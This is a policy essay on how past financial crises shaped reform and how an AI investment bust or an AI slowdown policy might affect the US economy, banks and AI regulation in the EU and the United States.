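In 2009 leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, met in London to deal with a global slump, as world leaders had in 1933. Gresham College's *The Great Depression and 'Embedded Liberalism'* describes how Prime Minister Gordon Brown, the host, cited the earlier meeting's failure as a warning. The G20's leaders had first met only in November 2008. In London they agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending capacity to $750 billion, and promised to stimulate their economies and avoid trade barriers. They also turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries.

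The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions did well in the 2008 financial crisis. World trade fell faster in the first year than it had after 1929, but it passed its old peak within about three years. Governments mostly kept their promise not to raise trade barriers, and they agreed on stricter rules for banks. Drezner credits this partly to American leadership, which China largely supported, and to the lack of a serious rival to open markets as an economic model.

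Critics reply that the institutions deserve less of the credit. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), the political scientist Eric Helleiner argues that the most important international rescue came from the Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to other central banks. These loans peaked at more than $500 billion and required neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress. China announced its huge stimulus several days before the G20 leaders first met. The Financial Stability Board can't compel any country to comply. By Helleiner's account, governments mainly preserved the financial system they already had.

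The two sides disagree more about what counts as success than about the facts. Governments succeeded if the aim was to prevent another Great Depression, whether or not the G20 was the reason, but their results were modest if the aim was to change how countries govern finance together.

In 2010 regulators agreed on Basel III, the new international standard for bank capital, in a fraction of the time that the first two Basel agreements had taken. It requires large international banks to fund themselves with more shareholders' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors or taxpayers. But Eichengreen points out that banks got their governments to weaken it. Negotiators lowered the proposed ratio of shareholders' capital to risk-weighted assets from 8% to 7%, and gave banks eight years to comply fully. A simpler limit lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital. At the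 end of 2025 American regulators had still not put the last part of the package into force.

Eichengreen's history of such efforts since 1867 suggests why 2009 went better than 1933. He argues that countries cooperate most easily when the issue is technical enough to leave to specialists, when they already have institutions for working together, when they want to preserve an arrangement rather than create one, and when they are on good terms. In 1933 the gold standard had mostly collapsed, the Nazis had just taken power in Germany, and experts disagreed about the cause of the slump. In 2009 governments had open trade and finance to protect, and they could work through the IMF and the Basel committee.

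By these conditions, an agreement to limit advanced AI would be harder to reach than anything the G20 achieved, because countries would have to create an arrangement with few institutions to build on and bad relations between the two leading powers. Agreement on common methods for testing AI systems looks more likely, since specialists could settle much of the detail, as they did with Basel III. But companies would probably lobby to weaken the tests, just as banks lobbied to weaken the Basel rules.

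Countries with bad relations can still cooperate. In the financial panic of 1907, the French and German central banks helped Britain protect its gold reserves, though Germany went to war with both countries seven years later. All three countries depended on the gold standard. The United States and China would need a similarly strong shared interest in limiting AI, and an economic downturn wouldn't by itself give them one.

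### Banking union in the euro area

Euro-area governments created something new during a crisis that was destroying public trust. Greek output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment across the currency area reached 12% in 2013. People in creditor countries blamed Greek and other southern governments for overspending, while many in the south blamed Germany and the officials who demanded cuts.

Banks and governments were also weakening each other's finances. Governments borrowed heavily to rescue their banks, and the banks held large amounts of their own governments' debt, which lost value whenever investors doubted it would be repaid. In June 2012, with Spain's banks in serious trouble, euro-area leaders agreed to create a single supervisor for their banks and, once it was in place, to allow their joint rescue fund to put money directly into failing banks. Economists had proposed a European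 bank supervisor well before the crisis, but national governments had not wanted to give up control.

The European Parliament voted roughly ten to one in September 2013 to have the European Central Bank supervise the largest banks, and the supervision began in November 2014. A second law, passed by 570 votes to 88, created a common authority to close failing banks and a fund that the banks pay for.

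While reform was under way in the debtor countries, trust in their national governments was collapsing. In the European elections of May 2014, a month after the second vote, the far-right National Front came first in France and the radical-left Syriza came first in Greece.

This was possible partly because, despite the erosion, mainstream parties still held most governments and most seats in the European Parliament, and few voters followed the details of bank supervision. Leaders also faced an immediate threat, since the euro might have broken up if they did nothing.

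They became less ambitious when that threat faded. In July 2012 the central bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and governments' borrowing costs began to fall. Two months later the German, Dutch and Finnish finance ministers declared that each country should pay for its banks' past losses, which undercut much of what leaders had agreed in June. The rescue fund has never put money directly into a bank. The European Commission proposed a shared system of deposit insurance in 2015, and ten years later governments had still not agreed to it. Drazen and Grilli's theory predicts this pattern, in which relief from a crisis lets each side hold out for longer.

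The parts of the EU's banking union that passed set up shared supervision and made banks pay for failures, while the missing part, common deposit insurance, would have exposed German savers to losses in other countries. Distrust between countries seems to have hindered reform most where one country's voters might have had to pay for another's mistakes. An AI agreement that relied on shared inspections might survive a bitter political period more easily than one that required rich countries to compensate poorer ones for slowing AI development.

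### What the successes share

In each successful case, reformers could name a culprit or a clear danger, had proposals they could adapt, and faced opponents who were disgraced or needed rescue. Most could also build on an existing institution. In all three American cases, a new president took office between the start of the crisis and the passage of the law, though Bush took office months before the Enron scandal.

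They also had to wait, and in most cases a second shock revived a reform that the first had not been enough to pass.

| Reform | Crisis began | Final approval | Months between | What revived it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glass-Steagall Act | October 1929 | June 1933 | 44 | Bank runs and the Pecora hearings |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | March 2000 | July 2002 | 28 | The WorldCom fraud |
| Dodd-Frank Act | September 2008 | July 2010 | 22 | Possibly the case against Goldman Sachs |
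| Basel III | September 2008 | December 2010 | 27 | Nothing obvious |
| Single euro-area bank supervisor | May 2010 | October 2013 | 41 | Spain's banking crisis |

Two to four years is a long time in AI, where the leading companies release stronger systems every few months. The delay would matter less if a bust slowed AI progress, but if the bust hit only share prices, lawmakers might finish their rules several generations of AI systems too late.

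These successes are weak evidence of how often crises lead to reform, because people are more likely to remember and study the crises that did. Romano cites work by the legal historian Stuart Banner showing that most new securities regulation in Britain and the United States has followed a stock market crash. That doesn't mean most crashes lead to regulation. If there had been 30 crashes and 10 major laws, all 10 laws could have followed crashes even though 20 of the crashes led to no major law.

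Crises that brought no reform are easy to find. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after making enormous bets with derivatives, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a rescue by the fund's lenders. The head of the agency that oversees futures markets had already suggested regulating more derivatives. Congress instead passed a law in 2000 that exempted most derivatives from regulation, and some of the exempted derivatives made the 2008 financial crisis much worse.

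Whether a crisis leads to reform also depends on luck. In early June 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley bill looked likely to fail or be weakened. If WorldCom had hidden its fraud until after the November elections, the dot-com bust might now be a standard example of a crash that brought little reform.

Looking only at financial reforms creates another bias, since financial crises draw attention to finance. A safety law may be a better guide to AI. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration backed a bill to tighten food and drug law, but versions of it stalled in Congress for five years. In the autumn of 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress passed a version of the bill the following June, adding a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. The country was in a deep recession at the time, but the recession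 didn't cause or prevent the reform.

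## How large a downturn an AI bust or a slowdown policy could cause

The political damage from an AI investment bust or a slowdown policy would depend on how far output fell and whether banks failed. Both are hard to forecast in late 2026, because the US economy is growing fast while AI shares are falling.

### A strong economy with falling AI shares

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the rate of the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Business investment rose at a rate of 16.1% (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese report on the same figures). Since business investment makes up about 14% of the economy, it added roughly 2.2 percentage points to growth.

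Much of that money went into AI, but the AI boom added much less to growth than the 2.2-point investment figure suggests, because much of the equipment was imported. Processors and memory chips come mostly from Asia, and many servers come from Asia or Mexico. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. Trade took 3.2 points off growth in that quarter, though not all of those imports were for AI.

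AI spending is probably between 2% and 3% of US output. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a projection that data centres would need about $700 billion in 2026, which is 2.2% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. The projection dates from 2025 and may well be too low, since the chipmaker Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. But some of the world's AI data centres are outside the United States.

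International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists think that AI investment is also offsetting the harm from the fighting with Iran, which has made oil and gas more expensive. In October the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and that the US economy would grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. According to AP's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), these forecasts assume that oil averages about $96 a barrel in 2026, up 41%, and that tankers can use the Strait of Hormuz again by March. If AI investment collapsed while oil was still expensive, nothing would offset the harm from high energy prices.

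AI shares fell sharply in November. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4% on the 5th, two days after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By the 8th, shares in the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that pay for most AI data centres, were 27% below their peak (Krugman, 2026, *After the Bubble Bursts*). The Nasdaq then lost 10%, or more than $4 trillion, in a week (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Shares rose when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the 23rd, but two days later the gains were fading and Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since October (Bomey, 2026, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*).

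The growth figures run only to September, so they can't show whether the fall in share prices has hurt the economy. An early estimate from the Atlanta Fed pointed to continued fast growth in the fourth quarter, but inflation-adjusted household spending did not grow in October.

### Less building and poorer households

An AI bust could cause a recession in three ways. Companies would build fewer data centres, shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, and lenders who lost money on AI would lend less to everyone else. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effects on building and household spending, but losses on debt are much harder to estimate.

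Suppose AI companies cut their spending in half, from $700 billion a year to $350 billion, and that half of this spending goes on imports, since nobody publishes an exact figure. American builders, engineers and suppliers would then lose $175 billion of business a year, about 0.55% of US output. This slightly understates the American loss, because US chip designers such as Nvidia keep part of the price of an imported server. The other $175 billion loss would fall mostly on Asian manufacturers. It would hurt Taiwan far more than America, because Taiwan's economy is about a thirtieth of the size.

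Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, uses the standard estimate that households spend about two cents less a year for each dollar their shares lose. If a 10% fall erased $4 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq's companies, they were worth about $40 trillion, and a 50% fall would erase $20 trillion. Foreigners own perhaps a fifth of American shares, so Americans would lose about $16 trillion and cut their spending by about $320 billion a year, or 1% of output.

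The table repeats this for a smaller bust and for one as severe as the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost about 80%. Builders and shop workers who lost income would spend less too, so the last column assumes that each dollar of direct loss ultimately reduces output by $1.50, and subtracts the result from the IMF's forecast of 2.3% growth in 2027.

| Fall in AI spending and in Nasdaq shares | Lost business for US builders and suppliers | Lost household spending | Direct loss, share of output | US growth in 2027 |
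| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $88 billion | $160 billion | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | $175 billion | $320 billion | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 80% | $280 billion | $510 billion | 2.5% | −1.4% |

On these assumptions, halving both AI spending and share prices would stop growth for a year, and a repeat of the dot-com crash would cause a moderate recession, milder than the one after 2008. Bivens similarly estimates that a $10 trillion loss of share wealth would lower spending by about 0.65% of output. That probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, though he adds that the economy might not be healthy.

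The losses could be larger. If AI companies now spend $1 trillion a year, halving that would cost American suppliers $250 billion rather than $175 billion. Households might also react more strongly than usual, because well-off people whose shares rose accounted for most of the recent growth in consumer spending.

There are also reasons to expect smaller losses. People usually spread spending cuts over a couple of years. The Federal Reserve could lower interest rates. Electricity might get cheaper, since data centres have been pushing up power prices, more for households than for businesses.

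### Whether other industries would take over

Krugman is more pessimistic than this arithmetic. He leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but writes that if it is, its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession". He calls the depth highly uncertain, but leans towards something worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. One of his precedents is Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s. He writes that when the railway companies stopped building, the fall in investment pushed the country into a nasty recession.

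Recovery from a burst bubble tends to be slow because lower interest rates don't revive the industry that overbuilt. When a central bank causes a recession by raising rates, it can usually revive construction by lowering them. But a company that already owns too many data centres won't want another at any interest rate. Another industry has to grow instead, which can take years. In an earlier post, *Warning*, Krugman doubted that the Federal Reserve could prevent a recession if the technology boom collapsed.

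The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered a reader who feared that an international AI slowdown would burst the AI bubble and "tank" the economy, and that politicians would therefore keep racing. Yglesias objected to the common practice of subtracting data-centre construction from GDP growth and treating the remainder as the growth there would have been without AI. He thinks the workers and capital now devoted to AI would move to something else rather than sit idle.

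The latest figures give Yglesias some support. In the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, by the government's first estimate, while housing investment shrank at a rate of 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres squeezed out home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall in housing investment to high mortgage rates. Both can be right, because AI companies compete with home buyers for loans, which tends to raise interest rates. Data centres and housing also compete for workers, such as electricians. With inflation at 3.8%, the economy doesn't have much spare capacity, so less AI spending might mainly bring down prices and mortgage rates.

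But a property developer needs land, permits and cheaper loans before hiring that electrician. If AI spending halved over three years, other industries could take on most of the workers. If it halved in six months, many would lose their jobs before other industries could hire them, and people who had just lost half their savings would not buy new flats. So Yglesias seems right about a gradual slowdown, and Krugman about a sudden bust.

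According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), the economy would take "a painful hit" from an AI bust, but economists, business leaders and financiers still disagree about how big it would be. Many of them think a large fall in AI investment could cripple growth even without a market crash.

Heavy public debt limits how governments could respond. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, IMF, 2026) also cites rising inflation and higher borrowing costs as limits. The Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates, and the US government pays nearly 5% to borrow for ten years. A bust would reduce inflation, making it easier to cut rates, but perhaps not in time to prevent the first round of job losses.

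### Whether banks would fail

A bust would probably help the far right much more if it caused banks to fail. Falling share prices rarely cause bank failures by themselves, but unpaid debts can, because a lender that isn't repaid may be unable to repay its own creditors.

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres out of profits. This year, AI spending at most of the American ones has exceeded the cash coming in, according to European Central Bank (ECB) findings reported by Croucher, and they have borrowed to cover the gap. In *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report, 樊 (2026) says companies issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31% of new bonds from highly rated non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

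Companies have promised much more than they have formally borrowed. The ECB counted over $4 trillion of commitments that eight technology firms do not record as debt, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted over $3 trillion at seven. A typical arrangement works like this:

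1. A hyperscaler signs a contract to rent a data centre that another company will build.
2. The builder borrows from banks, bond investors or private lending funds, and promises to repay them out of the rent.
3. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the data centre is in use.

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture of this type, in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%. As such data centres open, the obligations appear on the hyperscalers' books. If the companies' earnings fall short of expectations during the same years, their credit ratings will probably fall and new loans will cost them more.

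These trillions are unlikely to be lost. Microsoft and Alphabet will almost certainly pay their rent. The more vulnerable companies are smaller ones whose income depends on a few customers, who are often also their investors.

Vamvakidis and Wu report an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which companies receiving about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt had promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in exchange. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Both companies appear to be growing. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a big customer, and anyone who lent money against the developer's future payments loses too. The promised revenue in the 14 deals is about twice the debt, but running costs have to be paid from that revenue before lenders get anything, and bad news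 about one developer would cast doubt on many of the promises at the same time.

AI losses alone shouldn't break the largest US banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that these banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in big technology firms, data-centre developers, private lending vehicles and the utilities involved. Losing 15% of that, which would be a lot given how much of it strong companies owe, would cost the banks $150 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks still met their capital requirements after about $550 billion of hypothetical losses in a severe recession. However, a real bust would add AI losses to bad loans of other kinds.

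European officials also think their banks could cope. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says euro-area banks have plenty of capital and little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could suffer through their links with other financial firms. In May the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private lending and found "limited" direct losses for euro-area financial institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB warned that the danger would increase if private lending to AI companies kept growing quickly.

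The IMF is more concerned. In its adverse scenario, which covers more than AI, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

Trouble would probably start outside the banks. Private lending funds have promised to lend to many companies on demand. In a panic, those companies would draw on their loans just as investors tried to withdraw their money, and some funds are already limiting withdrawals. Pension funds and insurers own part of these loans and can't sell them quickly. Hedge funds are borrowing more heavily than at any time since records began in 2013. In 2008, banks stopped lending to one another partly because nobody knew who held the bad mortgages. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has said complex AI financing could likewise make it harder to see who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's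 Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

Housing is one large difference from 2008. American household debt is now below its usual level relative to the economy, and most homeowners could sell their house, pay off the mortgage and still have money left. About half the wealth Americans lost in 2008 was in their homes, and Bivens notes that people cut spending at least twice as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose as for each dollar they lose in shares.

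A bust in the next year would therefore be more likely to cause a normal recession than a financial crisis, though several large private lending funds might fail. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended similarly. Many companies that had laid cables went bankrupt and their creditors lost heavily, but the recession was mild, and customers eventually used the cables.

A later bust could be worse. The ECB cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms will invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. INET cites a projection that data centres will need over $1.4 trillion in 2030 alone, more than current markets could provide, so companies would have to find new lenders. If AI companies' profits don't keep up, a bust in 2029 would leave far more bad debt than one in 2027.

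### What a slowdown policy would cost

A slowdown policy can leave a country poorer than it would have been without causing a recession. Suppose the US economy would have grown by 2.3% a year for five years, and a policy lowers that to 1.8%. Output ends up about 2.4% smaller than it would have been, but still 9% larger than at the start, and nobody's income has to fall. Most of the research on elections after recessions doesn't apply to this kind of loss, because it can happen without anyone losing a job they already have.

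In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company that had built a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The company could presumably still sell the model during the wait, and it would need just as many data centres afterwards as before.

A 90-day wait would delay whatever the next model adds to the economy. If each new generation raised yearly output by 0.5%, a generous guess, the delay would cost about a quarter of that, or $40 billion (0.125% of yearly output). That growth would be postponed rather than lost. Repeated waits would cost more. If a company that produced a new generation every six months had to wait 90 days each time, each generation would take nine months, so progress would be a third slower. That would hurt chipmakers' sales over several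 years, but it seems unlikely to cause a recession.

A long pause on training more powerful systems would be a bigger shock, even if companies could keep selling existing ones. Many businesses have barely begun to use today's models, so AI could keep raising productivity for years. AI companies would still need computing power to run those models, and they would save what they now spend on training new ones. But investors are also funding data centres because they expect much better AI. Nobody knows how much of the planned spending depends on that expectation. If a quarter of it did, and share prices fell in proportion, the arithmetic in the table would leave US growth at about 1.1%. If half did, growth would stop for a year.

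The lost future growth could be far larger than either figure. If more advanced AI would have raised US growth from 2.3% to 5% a year, a ten-year pause would leave the economy 23% smaller than it could have been. A government should weigh that serious loss against the danger the pause was meant to reduce. But the economy would still have grown by about a quarter over the ten years, so there is little reason to expect this loss to cause the anger that follows a slump. The political danger comes mainly from the first year or two, when construction and share prices would fall.

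### Whether an announcement could start a bust

A government can phase in a rule to give builders and workers time to adjust, but share prices would still fall immediately because they depend on profits that investors expect many years ahead. If investors believed that a pause would begin in 2029, they would sell on the day the government announced it.

So far investors have reacted mildly to talk of slowing AI down. On 14 September 2026 Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3%, while Meta's, Microsoft's and Alphabet's rose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Chipmakers need AI companies to keep spending, but hyperscalers such as these three keep more cash if they spend less. Croucher quotes Richard Saperstein, an investment manager who thinks slower spending would make the AI boom last longer.

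Investors were much more frightened on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose over $2 trillion, because investors thought the election results could slow the building of data centres. Nvidia's shares fell 9% and those of its rival AMD fell 15%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the computing capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. Investors were also worried about financing and whether AI would be profitable, so expected policy caused only part of the fall.

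Even so, by the same method as in the table, a $2 trillion fall would lower American household spending by only about $32 billion, or 0.1% of output. The reaction in the debt market is more worrying. CoreWeave borrows to build data centres and rents them to AI companies, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. A company like that has to keep finding new loans, so it could fail within months if lenders expected a long pause.

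A 90-day wait would be very unlikely to start a bust, unless investors took it as the first step towards a much longer pause. An indefinite pause might well start one, especially if AI companies were deep in debt at the time. A government could lower the risk by letting companies finish the data centres they had begun and by saying in advance what would end the pause. It could also require banks to hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private lending funds, which Vamvakidis and Wu recommend anyway. That would make a financial crisis less likely even if the pause did cause a recession.

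If AI is a bubble, the bust would come sooner or later even without a slowdown policy. A pause that brought it forward to 2027 might do less economic harm than letting debts grow until 2030, though the government that ordered the pause would still get the blame.

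## How economic pressure has shaped AI rules, and what analysts expect from a bust

Governments have already changed AI policy for economic reasons, though not yet because of a recession. Slow growth gave European governments a reason to postpone AI rules they had already passed, while growth that depended on AI gave the White House a reason to resist rules.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A month later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a study of Europe's economic weaknesses, which the European Commission summarises in *The Draghi report*. He listed the AI Act among laws that left companies uncertain and could shut them out of innovation, according to Board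 Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025).

A year later, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, warned that Europe's "growth model is fading" and said the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. He did not object to the Act's first bans, and he thought codes of practice had made AI developers' duties clearer. But he wanted regulators in general to judge AI models after the fact, by the risks they had demonstrated, which would be too late for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

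Most of the speech covers other causes of slow growth, including US tariffs, Chinese competition and industrial electricity prices more than twice those in the United States. Draghi said the United States produced 40 large AI models in 2024, while the EU produced three. The high-risk rules can't have contributed much to that gap because they had not taken effect.

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The European Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The AI part came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The new dates below come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*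 (2026), except the date for the new ban, which comes from the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
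| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Worry about growth was probably one reason for the delay, but another was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't finished. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's original proposal, under which the high-risk rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The law as passed uses those final deadlines as the starting dates, so companies get the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner. In a statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), member states' governments defended the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe with better conditions for innovation and growth. Because late standards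 and slow growth both encouraged delay, it's impossible to say how long the delay would have been in a booming economy.

Europe's economy was growing slowly, so the omnibus is evidence about stagnation rather than recession. It fits the theory that people who see little improvement in their living standards will give up less for safety. It also shows that a divided parliament can still agree on AI law. The omnibus passed easily even though the far right had gained seats in the European Parliament two years earlier, but it mainly loosened rules.

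The delay matters less for advanced AI than it first seems, because it applies only to the high-risk rules, apart from four extra months for watermarks on systems already on sale. The separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, still apply. The omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time.

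If an AI investment bust or a recession came in 2027, it would hit while companies were preparing to meet the new dates for the high-risk rules. They would have a stronger economic argument for another delay than they had in 2025, and they could cite the earlier delay as a precedent.

### America's boom as a reason to avoid rules

In the United States, politicians have used the AI boom as an argument against regulation. In November 2025 President Donald Trump urged Congress to override state AI laws, writing that AI investment was helping make the American economy the hottest in the world and that state overregulation threatened it. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

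In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute recalls that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the economy depended on AI and that a downturn had to be avoided. Scherer took this as a hint that the government might rescue the industry, and says Sacks backed down after a public backlash. The same argument can be used against policies to slow AI, because if a fall in AI investment would cause a recession, a rule that discourages AI investment might cause one too.

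The federal government has also tied itself more closely to the industry. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the government has invested directly in AI companies, given tax breaks for data centres, sped up its own adoption of AI and arranged sales to other countries. A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when a safety rule lowers the company's profits.

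But this argument did not persuade everyone, even while the boom was strong. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. The White House later changed course, at least partly, and agreed on safety commitments with the leading companies in September 2026. A government can still regulate even when economic dependence makes it reluctant to.

### How a boom could make later limits harder

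In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that leave AI alone during the boom could still restrain it if they decided in a few years that it had become too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett imagines an international agreement that would ban training AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing power and gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. People could keep using existing systems.

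Barnett lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder to reach or enforce. Most are technical. For example, smugglers might spread chips too widely for anyone to find them, or researchers might learn to train dangerous systems with much less computing power. But two concern the economy:

- **Dependence.** As offices, armies and households rely more on AI, people see the cost of restraining it more clearly. Investors also build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so they would lose money if it stopped.
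- **Company influence.** AI companies tend to choose leaders who believe in the benefits of more advanced AI, and those leaders stand to gain enormously from it. They can lobby against limits, and may use their own AI systems to sway public opinion.

Barnett thinks that dependence on AI and company influence make each other worse. A country that depends on AI has to listen to the companies that supply it, and influential companies can persuade the country to depend on AI even more. Barnett considers company influence reversible, but thinks dependence would be difficult to reverse.

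The paper doesn't discuss recessions, but that distinction suggests what an AI investment bust would change. Companies could lose influence quickly if they lost money and public respect, but an accountant who used AI every day before the crash would probably still use it afterwards. Barnett's agreement lets people keep the systems they have, so this continued use would be less of an obstacle. The agreement would mainly threaten investors who had bet on better systems, and many of them would already have taken their losses after a bust.

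A bust could also make an agreement harder to enforce. Barnett wants governments to keep AI chips in a few large data centres, where inspectors can find them. If data-centre companies went bankrupt, their creditors might sell the chips to many small buyers, perhaps abroad. The losses would be temporary, but Barnett thinks a wide spread of chips might be practically irreversible.

The argument about dependence and influence is plausible, but Barnett doesn't measure either, and recent events fit it only in part. Barnett expected company leaders to fight restraint, but in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI down, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). However, Amodei opposes a general pause, and Sacks has called his plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies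 they were supposed to control.

If Barnett is roughly right, people who oppose a slowdown policy because a recession would weaken governments are overlooking a similar risk from a continued boom. Five more years of it would also weaken governments, by giving AI companies more money and voters more reasons to leave AI unregulated.

### Money for testing AI

Budgets for public testing bodies depend more on politicians' priorities than on the economy, at least in the two best-known cases. In 2023, while its economy was shrinking slightly, Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. For 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart, although the US economy grew by nearly 3% that year. In early 2025, when the country was not in a recession, the new administration planned staff cuts at the institute's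 parent agency. It later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on helping industry.

Two institutes are limited evidence, especially since Britain's recession in 2023 was very mild and no such body has yet been through a severe recession or a financial crisis. But testing AI takes little money. The British government spends about £1.2 trillion a year, so £100 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of its spending. A government could easily afford to keep testing AI in a recession, and would save almost nothing by cutting the budget. Still, a small agency with few supporters is easy to cut when every department has to give up something.

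### Autumn 2026

In late 2026 AI shares fell sharply while American governments were considering more AI rules than ever. Some might see this as a test of how a bust affects policy.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

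Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, but its members have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What stands out |
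| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast AI improves |

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

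On 3 November, voters sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure about data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

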